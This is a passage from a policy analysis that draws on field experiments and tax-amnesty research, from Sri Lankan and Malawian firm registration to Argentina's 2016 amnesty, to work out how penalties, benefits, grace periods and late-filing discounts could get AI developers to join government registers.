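Shortening a form reduces only the filing cost, K. A developer also weighs the exposure cost, X, and any benefit, B, of being registered. Economists have tested all three on small businesses, such as garages, grocers and hair salons, that had never registered with the state. These trials are the closest parallel to an AI register because they measured whether firms registered, rather than how much tax they paid. The firms were far smaller and poorer than most AI companies, so the size of the effects won't carry over, but the pattern of which offers worked and which failed is more likely to apply.

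### Paying firms to register in Sri Lanka

A Sri Lankan firm registers with its local Divisional Secretariat. The certificate lets it sell to the government, open a bank account in its own name and apply for most bank loans. Registering cost 500 to 1,000 rupees (about $4 to $9) and took a few days. In theory it created no new tax debt, because firms owed income tax on yearly profits above 300,000 rupees whether or not they had registered. In practice, registration made a firm easier for the tax office to find.

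De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2012), in *The demand for, and consequences of, formalization among informal firms*, went door to door in Colombo and Kandy to find 520 firms with one to 14 paid workers that said they weren't registered. About 61 percent of the owners said they would register if someone else paid the cost. The researchers split the firms at random into five groups of about a hundred. One group got no offer, and another got a brochure on how and why to register, plus a refund of the fee. The other three got the brochure and a promise of 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 rupees ($88, $175 or $350) if they registered by a deadline. The median firm's profit was 25,000 rupees a month, so the largest payment was worth about 1.6 months' profit.

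Only one of the 104 firms in the refund group registered, compared with two in the group that got no offer. In the payment groups, 16 and 13 firms registered for the two smaller payments and 30 for the largest. Many firms never received their offer, mostly because they already had some form of registration, for instance in a relative's name or at an old address. Among firms that did receive a payment offer, 17 to 22 percent registered for the two smaller payments and 48 percent for the largest.

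A payment adds to B in the registration condition. About half of the firms turned down $350 to register, even though the fee was only $9, so the other drawbacks of registering must have seemed worth roughly $350 to a typical owner. Some of those drawbacks were imaginary. When researchers asked owners how much tax a business earning 400,000 rupees a year would owe, half didn't know, and 88 percent of the rest guessed too high. The brochure covered myths about registration but persuaded almost nobody to register.

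The researchers went back to the 29 firms that had refused the largest payment. Fourteen had tried to register and found that they needed permission from whoever owned their land, often the government or a temple. Nine thought 40,000 rupees wasn't enough to make registering worthwhile, and only two of those accepted when the researchers doubled the offer. An AI provider could easily have the same problem as the fourteen if a form asks how a model it rents from another company was trained, and neither a fine nor a reward would help if it couldn't get that information.

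Firms that expected to grow to 15 or more workers were also less likely to accept the money. Sri Lankan labour rules become more expensive at about that size, so these owners may have been considering duties they didn't yet have. A lab that expects to cross a compute threshold next year could reason the same way.

Most of the firms that registered gained little. Surveys 15 to 31 months later found no increase in bank loans or government contracts, although the firms advertised more and used receipt books more often. Average profits rose, mainly because a few firms did very well. One was a sawmill that could now put an official stamp on its receipts, which let customers carry wood across municipal boundaries. The owner estimated that he had been losing a quarter of his sales to mills that had the stamp.

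### Help and inspections in Belo Horizonte

*A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?* (de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie, 2013) compared help and enforcement as ways to get firms to register in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, where about 72 percent of businesses were informal. The researchers worked with the state government, which wanted to know why its simpler registration process had brought in so few firms.

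No list of unregistered firms existed, so survey workers walked through 600 census blocks, photographed every business in a fixed building, and noted its address, trade, rough size and the name on its sign. They didn't speak to the owners, because it seemed unethical to ask people whether they had registered and then use the answers to send an inspector. The researchers then removed the firms that appeared on both the city's and the state's registers, which cut the list from about 10,000 firms to 7,852 that might be unregistered. This check was rough, since 1,455 of the 5,419 firms that interviewers later tried to survey turned out to be registered already.

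Some firms then received an 18-page brochure and a helpline number. Others got the brochure, free registration and a year of free accounting, together worth about $2,000. A third group went onto a list for city inspectors, who asked to see each firm's licence and gave firms without one 30 to 45 days to get it. After that, the inspectors could fine and close any firm that still had no licence.

Only one of the 328 firms in the free registration group took up the offer, though state officials had expected 15 percent to register. The brochure alone had no clear effect, and the full package lowered registration by about three percentage points. This is probably because the package described the standard scheme, which usually requires an accountant, just as the government was opening a simpler scheme to more small traders. Some owners who could have used the simpler scheme may have concluded that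 registration was too much trouble. An AI registry could make the same mistake by sending every provider a guide to the rules for high-risk systems.

The inspections worked, but how well depends on whether one counts the firms that officials meant to inspect or the firms that they actually inspected. Putting 577 firms on the inspectors' list raised registration by only 2 to 4 percentage points, or 11 to 22 firms. Inspectors found just 387 of them open, and 170 of those had a licence. Meanwhile, 47 percent of firms in the comparison group had also seen a city inspector in the past year, so being on the list raised the chance of a visit by only 13.5 points. If the whole gain came from those extra visits, then, taking a gain of 3 points,

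effect of one visit ≈ 3 / 13.5 ≈ 22 percentage points

The researchers' own estimates range from 21 to 27 points. The smaller figure is the better guide for an office planning inspections, because some of its targets will have closed, moved or already registered. The larger figure estimates how persuasive a visit is, but it is uncertain and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It may also be too high, because ordinary visits often only checked the permit for the shop's sign, while these inspectors asked for the licence. Part of the gain could therefore come from stricter visits rather than more of them.

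Firms responded by getting the city licence, the only registration that the inspectors could punish them for lacking. Neither tax registration nor the behaviour of neighbouring firms changed noticeably. The researchers estimate that each extra registration took about four extra visits and cost about $128, and that the government would recover this cost in taxes within a year. An AI registry would have to pay for its visits without that tax revenue.

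### Registering with and without tax in Malawi and Ghana

Malawi keeps business registration separate from tax registration. A business certificate carries no taxes or yearly fees, and the government hardly enforces the requirement to have one. For *How should the government bring small firms into the formal system?*, Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie sent a team to visit unregistered firms in Malawi's two main cities. The team filled in the forms, paid the fee and delivered the documents. Some firms got this help only for the business certificate, and some also got it for a tax number. Others got help with the certificate and an invitation to 20 hours of sessions with a bank, which offered them a business account at the end.

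| Offer | Firms | Got the business certificate | Got the tax number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the certificate | 745 | 75% | not offered |
| Help with the certificate and the tax number | 293 | 69% | 4% |
| Help with the certificate, plus bank sessions | 1,207 | 85% | not offered |

In later surveys, only 8 percent of firms that got no offer had a certificate. Penalties can't explain the response to the offers, and benefits explain little of it, since 28 percent of owners had been unable to name any advantage of registering. Removing K was enough because X was close to zero.

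Tax registration, by contrast, would have meant owing about $20 a month, a tenth of a typical firm's profit, and filing every month, with each trip to the tax office costing about $7. Mentioning tax also seems to have put some owners off the certificate, since take-up fell from 75 to 69 percent even though they could decline the tax number. Among women, take-up was only 58 percent.

Ghana has merged business and tax registration, as many countries have done for convenience. *Formalizing the Informal Sector in Ghana* (Asuming, Dzansi and Telli, 2025) tested three offers on 2,943 unregistered firms in and around Accra. Neither explaining the benefits nor waiving the fee made a measurable difference. Help with the paperwork raised registration by 7.2 percentage points, even though these firms still had to pay the fee. Owners who turned the offers down most often cited tax, and one said that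 people expect to be "hunted for taxes". Others disliked having to renew every year. None of the newly registered owners the researchers interviewed had yet had a visit from the tax authority.

Merging the two duties may not explain the whole gap between Malawi and Ghana, because the Malawian team also paid the fee and the Ghanaian researchers couldn't interview nearly a third of their firms at the end. But the results within Malawi, where one team offered the same help with both registrations, support that explanation.

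### When cheaper registration works

The registration condition explains why the same help can bring in most firms in one place and almost none in another. K alone keeps a developer off the register when

X ≤ pF + N + B < K + X

If X alone is larger than the right-hand side of the registration condition, the developer won't register even if the form is free and effortless. Suppose an ordinary provider's filing cost, K, is €340, and fear of a penalty, conscience and benefits are together worth €700 to it. If it expects scrutiny after registration to cost another €500 (X), it won't register, but it would if K were cut to €100. If it expects registration to lead to the €8,000 of documentation that a high-risk system needs, no cut in K would be enough. The law requires that documentation anyway, but an unregistered provider may hope that nobody will ask for it.

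*Informality*, a research review by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), reports that abolishing the registration fee in Brazil's national program for the smallest businesses had no effect, while a later cut in the monthly tax raised registration by about 11 percent. J-PAL's *Encouraging micro and small enterprises to formalize*, which covers eleven studies, found that most programs that offered information or lower fees failed, and that enforcement and extra incentives worked best.

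Ulyssea and colleagues also cite a model of Brazil's informal firms in which registration costs were the real obstacle for only 9 percent. About 42 percent could have afforded to register but earned more by staying out, and 49 percent were too unproductive to survive as registered businesses. AI providers are probably split differently, since more of them are likely to be unaware of the duty and few would close because they had to file a short form. But some, like the 42 percent, know the rule and see no reason to follow it.

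### British firms that register by choice

British firms with sales below a threshold don't have to register for VAT, yet many do. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, linked the tax records of almost a million companies from 2004 to 2014, as the threshold rose from £58,000 to £81,000. On average, 43 percent of the companies below it were registered. Some had probably forgotten to deregister after their sales fell, but almost half of those registered below the threshold in the first year were still registered three years later.

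These firms register because of who their customers are. A registered firm adds VAT to its prices, but it can reclaim the VAT on what it buys. A firm with £60,000 of sales might spend £20,000 on supplies, plus £4,000 of VAT. If its customers are registered businesses, it can charge them £72,000, and they reclaim the extra £12,000. They pay no more than before, and the firm gets its £4,000 back. If its customers are members of the public who won't pay more than £60,000 in total, £10,000 of that goes to the tax office, and the firm is £6,000 worse off even after getting its £4,000 back.

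The records fit this explanation. Companies were more likely to register by choice when their industry sold less to the public and when bought-in supplies made up more of their costs. Companies in the opposite position tended to keep their reported sales just under the threshold. Ulyssea and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil, where firms were more likely to be registered if their suppliers and customers were. They also found that stricter enforcement at one stage of a supply chain there raised registration at the others.

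An AI register offers no tax refund, so the nearest equivalent would be a buyer that needs its supplier to be registered. A hospital or bank that uses a high-risk system has legal duties of its own, and a supplier's registration number could save it some checking. Providers that sell to such customers would then have a commercial reason to register, but a provider that sells a phone app to the public would not.

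### What an AI register costs its members

The most visible cost of registering in New York is the developer's share of the oversight office's running costs. If five developers split a hypothetical $6 million budget equally, registering would save money for a company just over the revenue threshold only if the company put its chance of being caught unregistered at 78 percent or more.

Splitting the bill by revenue would change this. If the other four developers averaged $10 billion in revenue, a company with $505 million would pay about $75,000. With $20,000 of legal time, registering would cost it $95,000. Hiding for a year would risk $440,000 in fines and unpaid charges, so registering would be cheaper if the chance of being caught were above 22 percent. Each of the larger companies would pay nearly $300,000 more, a tiny share of its revenue. The statute doesn't say how to calculate the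 shares, so the department may be able to choose this method without a new law.

Disclosing ownership is a drawback mainly for private companies, whose investors may not want competitors to know what they hold. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's registration program as one of the differences between its law and California's, so a lab can avoid this disclosure only by keeping its models out of New York. Few labs would give up that market to keep their shareholders private.

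The heaviest burden is probably the duties that come with being a large frontier developer. These apply whether or not a company files, but filing amounts to a signed admission that it is one, which makes it hard to argue later about how to count its training operations. OpenAI and Anthropic lose nothing by this admission, because nobody doubts their status, but it could matter more than the fee to a lab near a threshold.

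### What a register could offer

Governments can't copy the cash payments from Sri Lanka, and De Mel and colleagues say they shouldn't. Governments can instead offer benefits that are cheap to provide and valuable to developers.

Public contracts are the simplest incentive. The EU already bars public authorities from using high-risk systems that are missing from its database, and a government could go further by asking every bidder that offers an AI product for a registration number or a short statement of why it doesn't need one. This would work well, but only on firms that sell to the state. In Sri Lanka, firms also needed a certificate to sell to the government, but newly registered firms were no more likely to apply for a contract, probably because most had nothing the government wanted.

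Recognition by other governments would appeal more to frontier developers, which California, New York and Illinois all now regulate. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so one set of documents could serve both states. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Some duties would stay separate, such as reporting serious safety incidents, which developers must do within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Registering in New York also can't earn a developer credit in California, which has no register. The saving would be small next to these companies' revenue, though their lawyers might value having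 one official reading of a document instead of three.

Legal certainty may be the most valuable benefit of registering for ordinary providers. A regulator could promise not to fine a registered provider for misclassifying a system until it has told the provider of the error, as long as the provider honestly explained the classification. If a firm sees a 10 percent chance that it has misclassified its system and expects a €50,000 fine for the mistake, the promise is worth €5,000 to it, far more than the cost of filing. The promise would cost the regulator little. The protection would have to exclude firms that described their systems falsely, because those are the firms inspectors most need to find.

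Confidentiality reduces what developers lose by registering (X) rather than adding to what they gain (B). New York lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from their published transparency reports if they justify the cuts and keep records of them, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A register could similarly keep shareholders' names out of public view. Confidentiality conflicts somewhat with states recognizing each other's registrations, because each extra office that receives a file makes a leak more likely.

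A benefit may not persuade anyone to register if they don't receive it in practice. In Malawi, firms needed the certificate to open a business bank account, but firms that got only the certificate rarely opened one. Of the firms invited to the bank sessions, 64 percent opened an account, and over the next three years the invited firms' profits were 15 percent higher than those of firms that got no offer. An AI registry that offers easier access to public contracts should probably link its records directly to the government's purchasing system, so that registered providers don't have to work out how to use their registration numbers.

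Benefits also affect whether developers stay registered. In Colombia, visits from officials persuaded firms to register, but the effect disappeared within a year. J-PAL concludes that the owners had tried registration and found that it wasn't worth it. New York's statements lapse after two years, so its office will see at the end of 2028 whether developers stay registered.

### Would they have registered anyway?

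A common objection to rewards is that they go to people who would have complied without them. In the Malawian experiment, this happened with tax registration but much less with the business certificate. About 4 percent of firms took up the offer of help with a tax number, but 6 percent of the firms that got no offer obtained one anyway, and the offer didn't raise the share of firms with a number. Campos and colleagues conclude that they had helped the few firms that were going to register for tax anyway. The offer of help with the business certificate raised the share of registered firms from 8 to about 60 percent, so only about one in eight of the firms that registered would have done so without it. Adding the bank sessions raised the share by another 12 points, which is the best evidence here that a benefit attracts firms that help with filing doesn't.

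If a benefit costs the registry b for each registered firm, and raises the registration rate from c to r, then each additional registration costs

b × r / (r − c)

At Malawi's $27 per registration, each additional registration costs about $31. If a benefit costing b per firm raises compliance from 70 to 80 percent, each additional registration costs 8b, because seven of every eight firms that collect the benefit would have registered without it. Almost all well-known frontier developers will register anyway, so a benefit would add practically no registrations among them. It might improve the quality of their registrations if a developer lost it whenever its statement went out of date.

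Benefits that raise registration can still be expensive. In Benin, the strongest of three packages of help raised registration by 16 percentage points from almost nothing, but it cost more than $1,000 for each firm that registered, according to CEPR, a research network. *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense?*, the study behind those figures, recommends concentrating on firms that already resemble registered ones, since they respond more. *A meta-analysis of formalization interventions targeted at informal firms*, from the International Institute of Social Studies, finds limited evidence that larger benefits raise registration.

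The firms that respond to a benefit may be the least important to register. Suppose that 80 of 100 providers expect registration to cost them €1,000 and the other 20, which have riskier systems, expect it to cost €10,000. A benefit worth €2,000 would bring in all 80 and none of the 20. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, but the Sri Lankan owners who turned down money because they expected to grow suggest that it could happen.

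Benefits could still help an office catch the other 20 by leaving it fewer firms to look for. If 1,000 providers should register and 500 have, an office that can investigate 50 missing firms a year will reach 10 percent of them. If a benefit brings in another 300, the same staff can reach 25 percent of the remaining 200. The office would need a list of likely providers to compare with its register, as the researchers in Belo Horizonte did before they could send out inspectors.

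## Amnesties and voluntary disclosure programs

Shorter forms and better benefits make registering more attractive to a developer that can still do it on time, but one that has missed the deadline has an extra reason to stay hidden, because filing now shows the authority that it should have filed earlier. Tax authorities address this by lowering the penalty for people who come forward before they are caught. An amnesty does this for a limited period, often two or three months, while a voluntary disclosure program is permanent or long-running.

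### When a reduced penalty brings a developer in

Suppose a company should have registered in New York on 1 January 2027 and still hasn't a year later. Its daily fines have reached $365,000. If it files and the office collects the whole fine, it pays $365,000 for certain. If it stays hidden, it pays only if the office finds it. Leaving aside the costs of registration itself, the company has no financial reason to come forward, and each day's fine makes coming forward more expensive.

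Now suppose the office accepts a reduced penalty, R, from late filers. The company comes forward if

R < pF

If a company has a 10 percent chance of being caught, its expected penalty, pF, is $36,500, so the reduced penalty has to be lower than that to attract it. With a 50 percent chance, any reduced penalty below $182,500 would work. An amnesty that charged $50,000 would attract only companies that think their chance of being caught is above about 14 percent.

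A company that chose not to register presumably thought it was unlikely to be caught. Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, points out that a rational evader will disclose only after learning something new. Her example is Germany, which from February 2010 bought customer data that former bank employees had taken from tax havens. Evaders who had felt safe then had to wonder whether their names were in the data. An amnesty therefore works best when detection has just become more likely, for instance when cloud providers start reporting their largest customers.

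Waiving the fine won't help much if the fine wasn't the main reason a lab didn't register. If an amnesty waived the fine but still collected the $1.2 million cost share from the earlier example, a lab just above New York's revenue threshold would come forward only if it thought it had at least a 77 percent chance of being caught, about the same chance that would have made it register on time. Waiving the cost share too would bring the lab in sooner, but the companies that registered on time would have paid the lab's share.

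### What an expected amnesty costs

Developers who haven't yet decided whether to register also notice amnesties. If they expect a future one, they weigh a lower penalty than the one in the statute.

Langenmayr models this as an option. People decide whether to evade before they know how likely detection will be. Later they find out whether the chance is high or low, and if a disclosure program exists, they can use it when the chance turns out to be high. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to register. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that detection will turn out to be easy (p = 60 percent) or hard (p = 10 percent). With no program, its average penalty for hiding is

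0.5 × 0.6 × $365,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $365,000 = $127,750

With a program that charges $100,000, the company stays hidden if detection is hard and discloses if it is easy, because $100,000 is less than the $219,000 it would otherwise expect to pay. Its average penalty falls to

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $36,500 = $68,250

If registering costs the company $90,000 more than it gains, it would register without the program and hide with it.

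In Langenmayr's model, people with the strongest consciences never evade, people with the weakest evade and never disclose, and a group in between evades and discloses if detection becomes likely. The disclosure program increases the number of evaders. It still raises net revenue if the government sets the disclosure penalty well and investigations cost money, because evaders can assemble their own records much more cheaply than inspectors can. If investigations cost nothing, the government would do best to set the disclosure penalty so high that nobody used the program.

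To check whether the savings are real, she surveyed German tax offices and got 18 answers from 12 of the 16 states. About 60 percent said that a voluntary disclosure significantly reduced their work, while about 16 percent said it added work because they had to check the taxpayer's information. From the offices' estimates, she calculates that assessing a case of hidden foreign income costs about €2,600 after a disclosure and €22,400 without one. A typical disclosure brought in €38,000 to €51,000, so investigating such a case would cost roughly half of the tax recovered. Voluntary disclosure would probably save an AI registry a lot of work too, since a lab knows how many operations it used, while an official would have to work it out from cloud bills.

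In the model in *Coming Clean on Your Taxes* (Beer and De Mooij, 2023), a surprise program should have generous terms, and it can even make sense to pay evaders to come forward. An anticipated program, however, leads people who would have paid their taxes to evade instead, so it is worthwhile only if evasion does harm beyond the lost revenue. That exception may matter more for AI than for tax, because the main harm from an unregistered developer is that the government doesn't know about the developer.

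Langenmayr also tested whether the 2009 US program for hidden offshore accounts increased evasion. She compared Americans' deposits in a group of offshore banking centres, including the Cayman Islands and Singapore, with those of a "synthetic" United States, a weighted average of other countries (77 percent Canada, with smaller shares of Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden) whose deposits had followed the American pattern before 2009. Both fell after the program began, but American deposits fell less, and the gap widened after the program closed. She concludes that the program made evasion more attractive because people expected another lenient offer later. The US did run further programs in 2011 and 2012.

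This test is weaker than the model, and its finding is plausible but not settled by these data. The data count deposits whether or not the owner declares them, so a disclosed account left abroad still counts. They also exclude Switzerland, where American enforcement was strongest, so some of the gap could be money that moved from Swiss banks to other havens. Langenmayr acknowledges that the euro crisis may have reduced the comparison countries' deposits in 2010.

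### Americans who disclosed quietly

The US program was part of a larger campaign against offshore tax evasion. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them every year, and for decades many hid the money in countries with bank secrecy. In 2008 a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS told the authorities how the bank helped clients evade tax. UBS paid a $780 million fine, and in 2009 Switzerland agreed to hand over the names of 4,450 customers. Several tax havens also signed agreements to share bank information on request. The program ran from March to October 2009 and let evaders avoid prosecution by paying six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20 percent of that tax, and another 20 percent of the value of the disclosed assets.

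Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, found that the campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most of them never joined the program and instead began filing the annual report without admitting that they should have filed it before.

People who make quiet disclosures don't announce them, so the researchers inferred these cases from the records. They counted people with US addresses who filed a foreign account report after at least three years without one. Including program participants, there were around 40,000 such people in each year from 2005 to 2008, and around 90,000 in 2009. About 15,000 of the 2009 group had joined the program, so roughly 35,000 of the 50,000 extra people had come forward on their own.

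Some of these 35,000 could have been honest taxpayers who had just opened an account or heard about the form, so Johannesen and colleagues looked for signs of earlier evasion. The number of first-time filers with accounts in tax havens rose by 200 percent, compared with 65 percent for those with accounts elsewhere. It barely changed among Americans living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account. The researchers then compared first-time filers' tax returns with those of people who had reported the same number of accounts every year. First-time filers' reported interest, dividends and capital gains rose by about 63 percent relative to the comparison group, while their wages and business income hardly changed. US banks' reports didn't show the extra interest and dividends, so the money almost certainly came from abroad. First-time filers were also twice as likely as before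 to correct an old tax return, though only about 6 percent did.

The evidence is strong that many people disclosed quietly, although it can't identify them individually. The 65 percent rise outside the havens suggests that some newcomers had never evaded tax. The study also measures the whole campaign, so it can't show how many people would have come forward if the government had pursued the banks without offering a program.

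People seem to have chosen between the program and a quiet filing based on their risk. About 45 percent of program participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the people whom the campaign led to file quietly. More than 10 percent of the quiet group disclosed an account in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown hadn't targeted, but almost no participants did. Participants also had larger accounts. The program was expensive, with Langenmayr reporting a median penalty of about $108,000, compared with a median of about $16,000 for tax and interest.

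An AI developer that missed the registration deadline would face a similar choice. If the reduced penalty is $50,000 and the developer sees only a 10 percent chance that the office will ask about its past after an ordinary filing, filing quietly costs it $36,500 on average, so it will skip the program. When a taxpayer discloses quietly, the tax office loses the back taxes. An AI registry loses much less, because it mainly needs to know who the developer is now. It should therefore make quiet late filing easy, at least for small providers, instead of requiring a formal confession from everyone who is late.

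### Argentina's third attempt

Argentina ran three amnesties within seven years. The first two, in 2009 and 2013–15, revealed assets worth between 0.5 and 1.3 percent of GDP. In the third, from August 2016 to March 2017, nearly 255,000 people and firms disclosed assets worth $117 billion, or 21 percent of GDP. Nearly all the disclosures went through the official program, probably because its terms were much better than the American ones. It forgave all past tax for a single payment of at most 15 percent.

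Cheapness can't explain the difference between the Argentine amnesties, because the third was the most expensive. The highest penalty rate was 8 percent in 2009 and zero in 2013–15. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo (2025), in *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets*, give five reasons for the success of the third:

- Argentina had just agreed to exchange bank information automatically with other countries, including Switzerland and Uruguay.
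- The Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, had appeared a few months earlier.
- The government cut the wealth tax, proposed to abolish it, and exempted people who had filed properly in 2014 and 2015 from paying it for three years.
- Wealthy Argentines trusted the new government, which used the proceeds to pay pensioners.
- The tax authority advertised heavily and supplied instructions, videos and an app that calculated the penalty.

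The researchers think the new information agreements were probably the most important factor, but they can't separate the agreements' effect from those of the other factors. Disclosures of assets inside Argentina came to more than 3 percent of GDP, although domestic enforcement hadn't changed. The threat of detection through foreign information also lay mostly in the future, because the exchanges began only in 2018. Argentina has prosecuted very few people since then.

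The deadline also mattered. The rate for large amounts rose from 10 to 15 percent after 31 December 2016, and most disclosures came that December. Foreign assets on wealth tax returns quadrupled in 2016 and stayed high, much as people tend to keep reporting steady income after an audit.

Few countries could repeat this result, because Argentines held offshore wealth equal to about 36.5 percent of GDP before the amnesty, nearly four times the world average. Programs in Colombia, Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and the United States revealed no more than 1.8 percent of GDP. The promises to participants didn't last. People had come forward expecting the wealth tax to disappear, but in 2019 a new government raised its top rate on foreign assets to 2.25 percent, the highest in three decades. After another amnesty in 2024, Argentines have reason to expect more of them and to doubt the promises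 that come with them.

### Repeated amnesties in US states

Tax amnesties became routine in American states. Arizona held the first in 1982, and by the early 2010s, 45 states and the District of Columbia had held about 115 between them, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours lower taxes. Mikesell and Ross (2012) argue in *FAST MONEY?* that the purpose of amnesties shifted over those years from improving tax administration to raising money. They found that most of the features that raise more money also get in the way of good administration.

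Taxpayers can often predict an amnesty. Luitel and Tosun (2014), in *A reexamination of state fiscal health and amnesty enactment*, found that a state's budget troubles predict amnesties better than the amount it could expect to collect. Bills also take months to pass, which gives people time to stop paying and wait. To test whether people do this, Ross and Buckwalter (2013), in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, compared amnesties that excluded recent debts with amnesties that accepted them. Revenue just before the amnesty was higher in states that excluded recent debts. They estimate that 4 to 6 percent of a typical amnesty's revenue was tax that people had deliberately delayed, or 13 to 16 percent by another method.

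Companies may also become less compliant after an amnesty. Research described on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) found that firms' effective state tax rates fell by 8 to 18 percent relative to similar firms after a state's first amnesty, and the fall was slightly larger after the second. Effective rates also reflect legal tax planning, so they don't measure evasion alone, but the research covers the kind of large company that an AI registry would most need to keep honest.

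Studies disagree about how amnesties affect revenue in the long run. Luitel and Mahar, in *Is a tax amnesty a good fiscal policy?*, question the statistics behind the favourable studies. Le Borgne and Baer (2008), in *Tax Amnesties*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, conclude that successful amnesties are exceptions and that the costs often exceed the benefits. States still hold them, and the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) cite Illinois, whose governor proposed one in 2025. Pew also reports advice from Justin Ross, one of the economists behind the estimates of delayed payment, that states leave out debts they already know about, since they should be able to collect those without waiving the penalty.

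### Standing offers that few people use

A permanent program avoids the bursts of disclosures and the waiting that temporary amnesties cause, but it can fail if it attracts few people. The IRS's Voluntary Disclosure Practice, which is for people who fear criminal prosecution, completed 161 cases in almost six years up to August 2024, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Voluntary Disclosure Practice Changes* (2026). The IRS counted 45,000 disclosures in its offshore programs between 2009 and 2014. The two groups differ, because the offshore programs followed a crackdown and drew many people with small accounts, but 161 is still very few.

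The terms probably explain much of this. Participants accept a civil fraud penalty of 75 percent of the tax for their worst year, and they can't appeal. If they disagree with the examiner, the IRS removes them from the program after they have told it everything. In December 2025 the IRS (2025) proposed replacing the 75 percent penalty with a 20 percent penalty for each of six years of amended returns, and requiring full payment within three months of conditional approval. The Advocate welcomed the lower rate but warned that six yearly penalties could cost some people as much as the old one, and that the payment rule would shut out anyone who couldn't pay in time. An AI registry should publish a fixed penalty for late filing, so that developers know what they will pay before they identify themselves.

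The IRS treats mistakes in workplace pension plans more gently, under a system it expanded in October 2026 (*Treasury and IRS Overhaul Retirement Plan Fixes, Launch New IRA Correction Program*, 2026). An employer can correct many errors without contacting the IRS and can submit others for approval, for a fee. If an auditor finds the error first, the employer negotiates a larger payment. A similar system would suit developers that have registered but made mistakes. A company that noticed it had left a shareholder out of its New York statement could correct the statement free of charge, but would pay if the office found the omission first.

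### A first window for AI registers

A new register has no past evasion to forgive, so a grace period when it opens can't reward years of hiding, as a tax amnesty can. If New York's office announced that it wouldn't fine developers who file by 31 March 2027, it would give up at most about $90,000 in fines per company. The medical journals allowed a similar grace period in 2005 for trials already under way.

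A grace period for registration does little for well-known frontier developers, whose lawyers already know the deadline. It would help ordinary providers in the EU much more, partly because it isn't clear whether their duty to register began in August 2026. The European Commission and national authorities could remove this uncertainty by announcing that they will treat any registration before a stated date as on time. The grace period should start when the first clear guidance and the working form are both available, because providers can't use it to file a form they don't understand.

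Setting a clear end to an amnesty is harder than setting a clear start. The EU postponed its high-risk rules at the last minute, which gave nothing to firms that had prepared early, so providers may wait to see whether the next date moves too. Writing the closing date into the law would help, because officials could not then extend it in response to late complaints. The law should also limit each developer to one window, so that the program can be permanent without becoming a repeated amnesty. A lab that first passes New York's revenue threshold in 2027 would have a window that opens on 1 January 2028 and lasts, say, 60 days.

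The office needs to show soon after the window closes that it is looking for developers that did not register. Argentina's threat worked before the bank data arrived, but an AI office will deal with the same few law firms every year, and they will learn if its threats are empty. In the first month, the office could match its register against public product listings and large-model announcements, write to the companies that are missing, and publish how many letters it sent. It should deny any discount to companies it has already contacted, as the 2009 US program excluded people under investigation.

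### A permanent discount for late filers

Some developers will still file late after the window closes. The standing discount has to be large enough to bring them in but small enough that developers don't wait to file. The example of the company that thinks detection is equally likely to be easy or hard shows this trade-off.

| Penalty for filing late without a letter, after one year | Company comes forward if its chance of being caught is above | Average penalty if it plans to hide and file later |
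|---|---|---|
| No discount: $365,000 | never | $127,750 |
| Half: $182,500 | 50% | $109,500 |
| One fifth: $73,000 | 20% | $54,750 |

For large frontier developers, a discount of about half on the late-filing penalty seems right. They can afford advice, so their late filings are more likely to be deliberate, and a bigger discount would mostly reward waiting. Ordinary providers are usually late because they didn't know about the duty, so the prospect of a discount wouldn't have led them to delay. Their penalty for a first late filing could be close to zero if they file before the office writes to them.

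In summer 2026, the IRS began automatically applying penalty relief to taxpayers with good records. This model doesn't transfer directly to AI registration because the relief generally excludes the closest equivalents, which are information returns and returns that people file only after infrequent events. A provider filing for the first time also has no record, so a registry would have to grant the first exemption from penalties unconditionally.

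### Whether late filing exposes the past

A company that files its disclosure statement late in New York also signals that it has probably owed safety documents to the state for some time. It may fear the Attorney General's penalties for not providing them more than the fine for filing late.

Suppose the office waives the whole $365,000 fine, but the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that filing late will lead to a $1 million penalty. Its expected cost of filing is then $200,000. If it hides and the office catches it, it expects to pay the fine plus that $200,000, or $565,000. It will come forward only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 35 percent, even though the amnesty is nominally free.

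Complete immunity would remove this obstacle, but it would also let a lab hide a serious safety incident and later clear its record by filling in a short form. A better, narrower rule would bar the state from using a late filing as evidence that the company had missed earlier paperwork, but leave the state free to act on a safety incident, a false statement or anything it learns from another source. In the example, if that rule cut the 20 percent to 5, filing would cost the company $50,000 on average, and the company would come forward if its chance of being caught were above about 12 percent.

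The form can undermine this protection by asking when a system first went on sale. The date is useful to an inspector, but it also shows how late the filing is. The registry could still ask for it, as long as the form states next to the question what the law does and does not allow the authority to do with the answer.

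## Social norms, appeals and publicity

Some developers would register even without a threat, out of conscience or to avoid embarrassment. The registration condition includes these motives as the norm cost, N. Tax authorities have tried to raise N by telling people that most others pay, appealing to duty or to the public services that taxes fund, and publishing the names of people who owe tax. A message about other people or about duty is usually one sentence in a letter. Publishing names is harsher, and it can also raise p, the chance of detection, because readers who know more than the authority may report what they know.

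### What an average letter achieves

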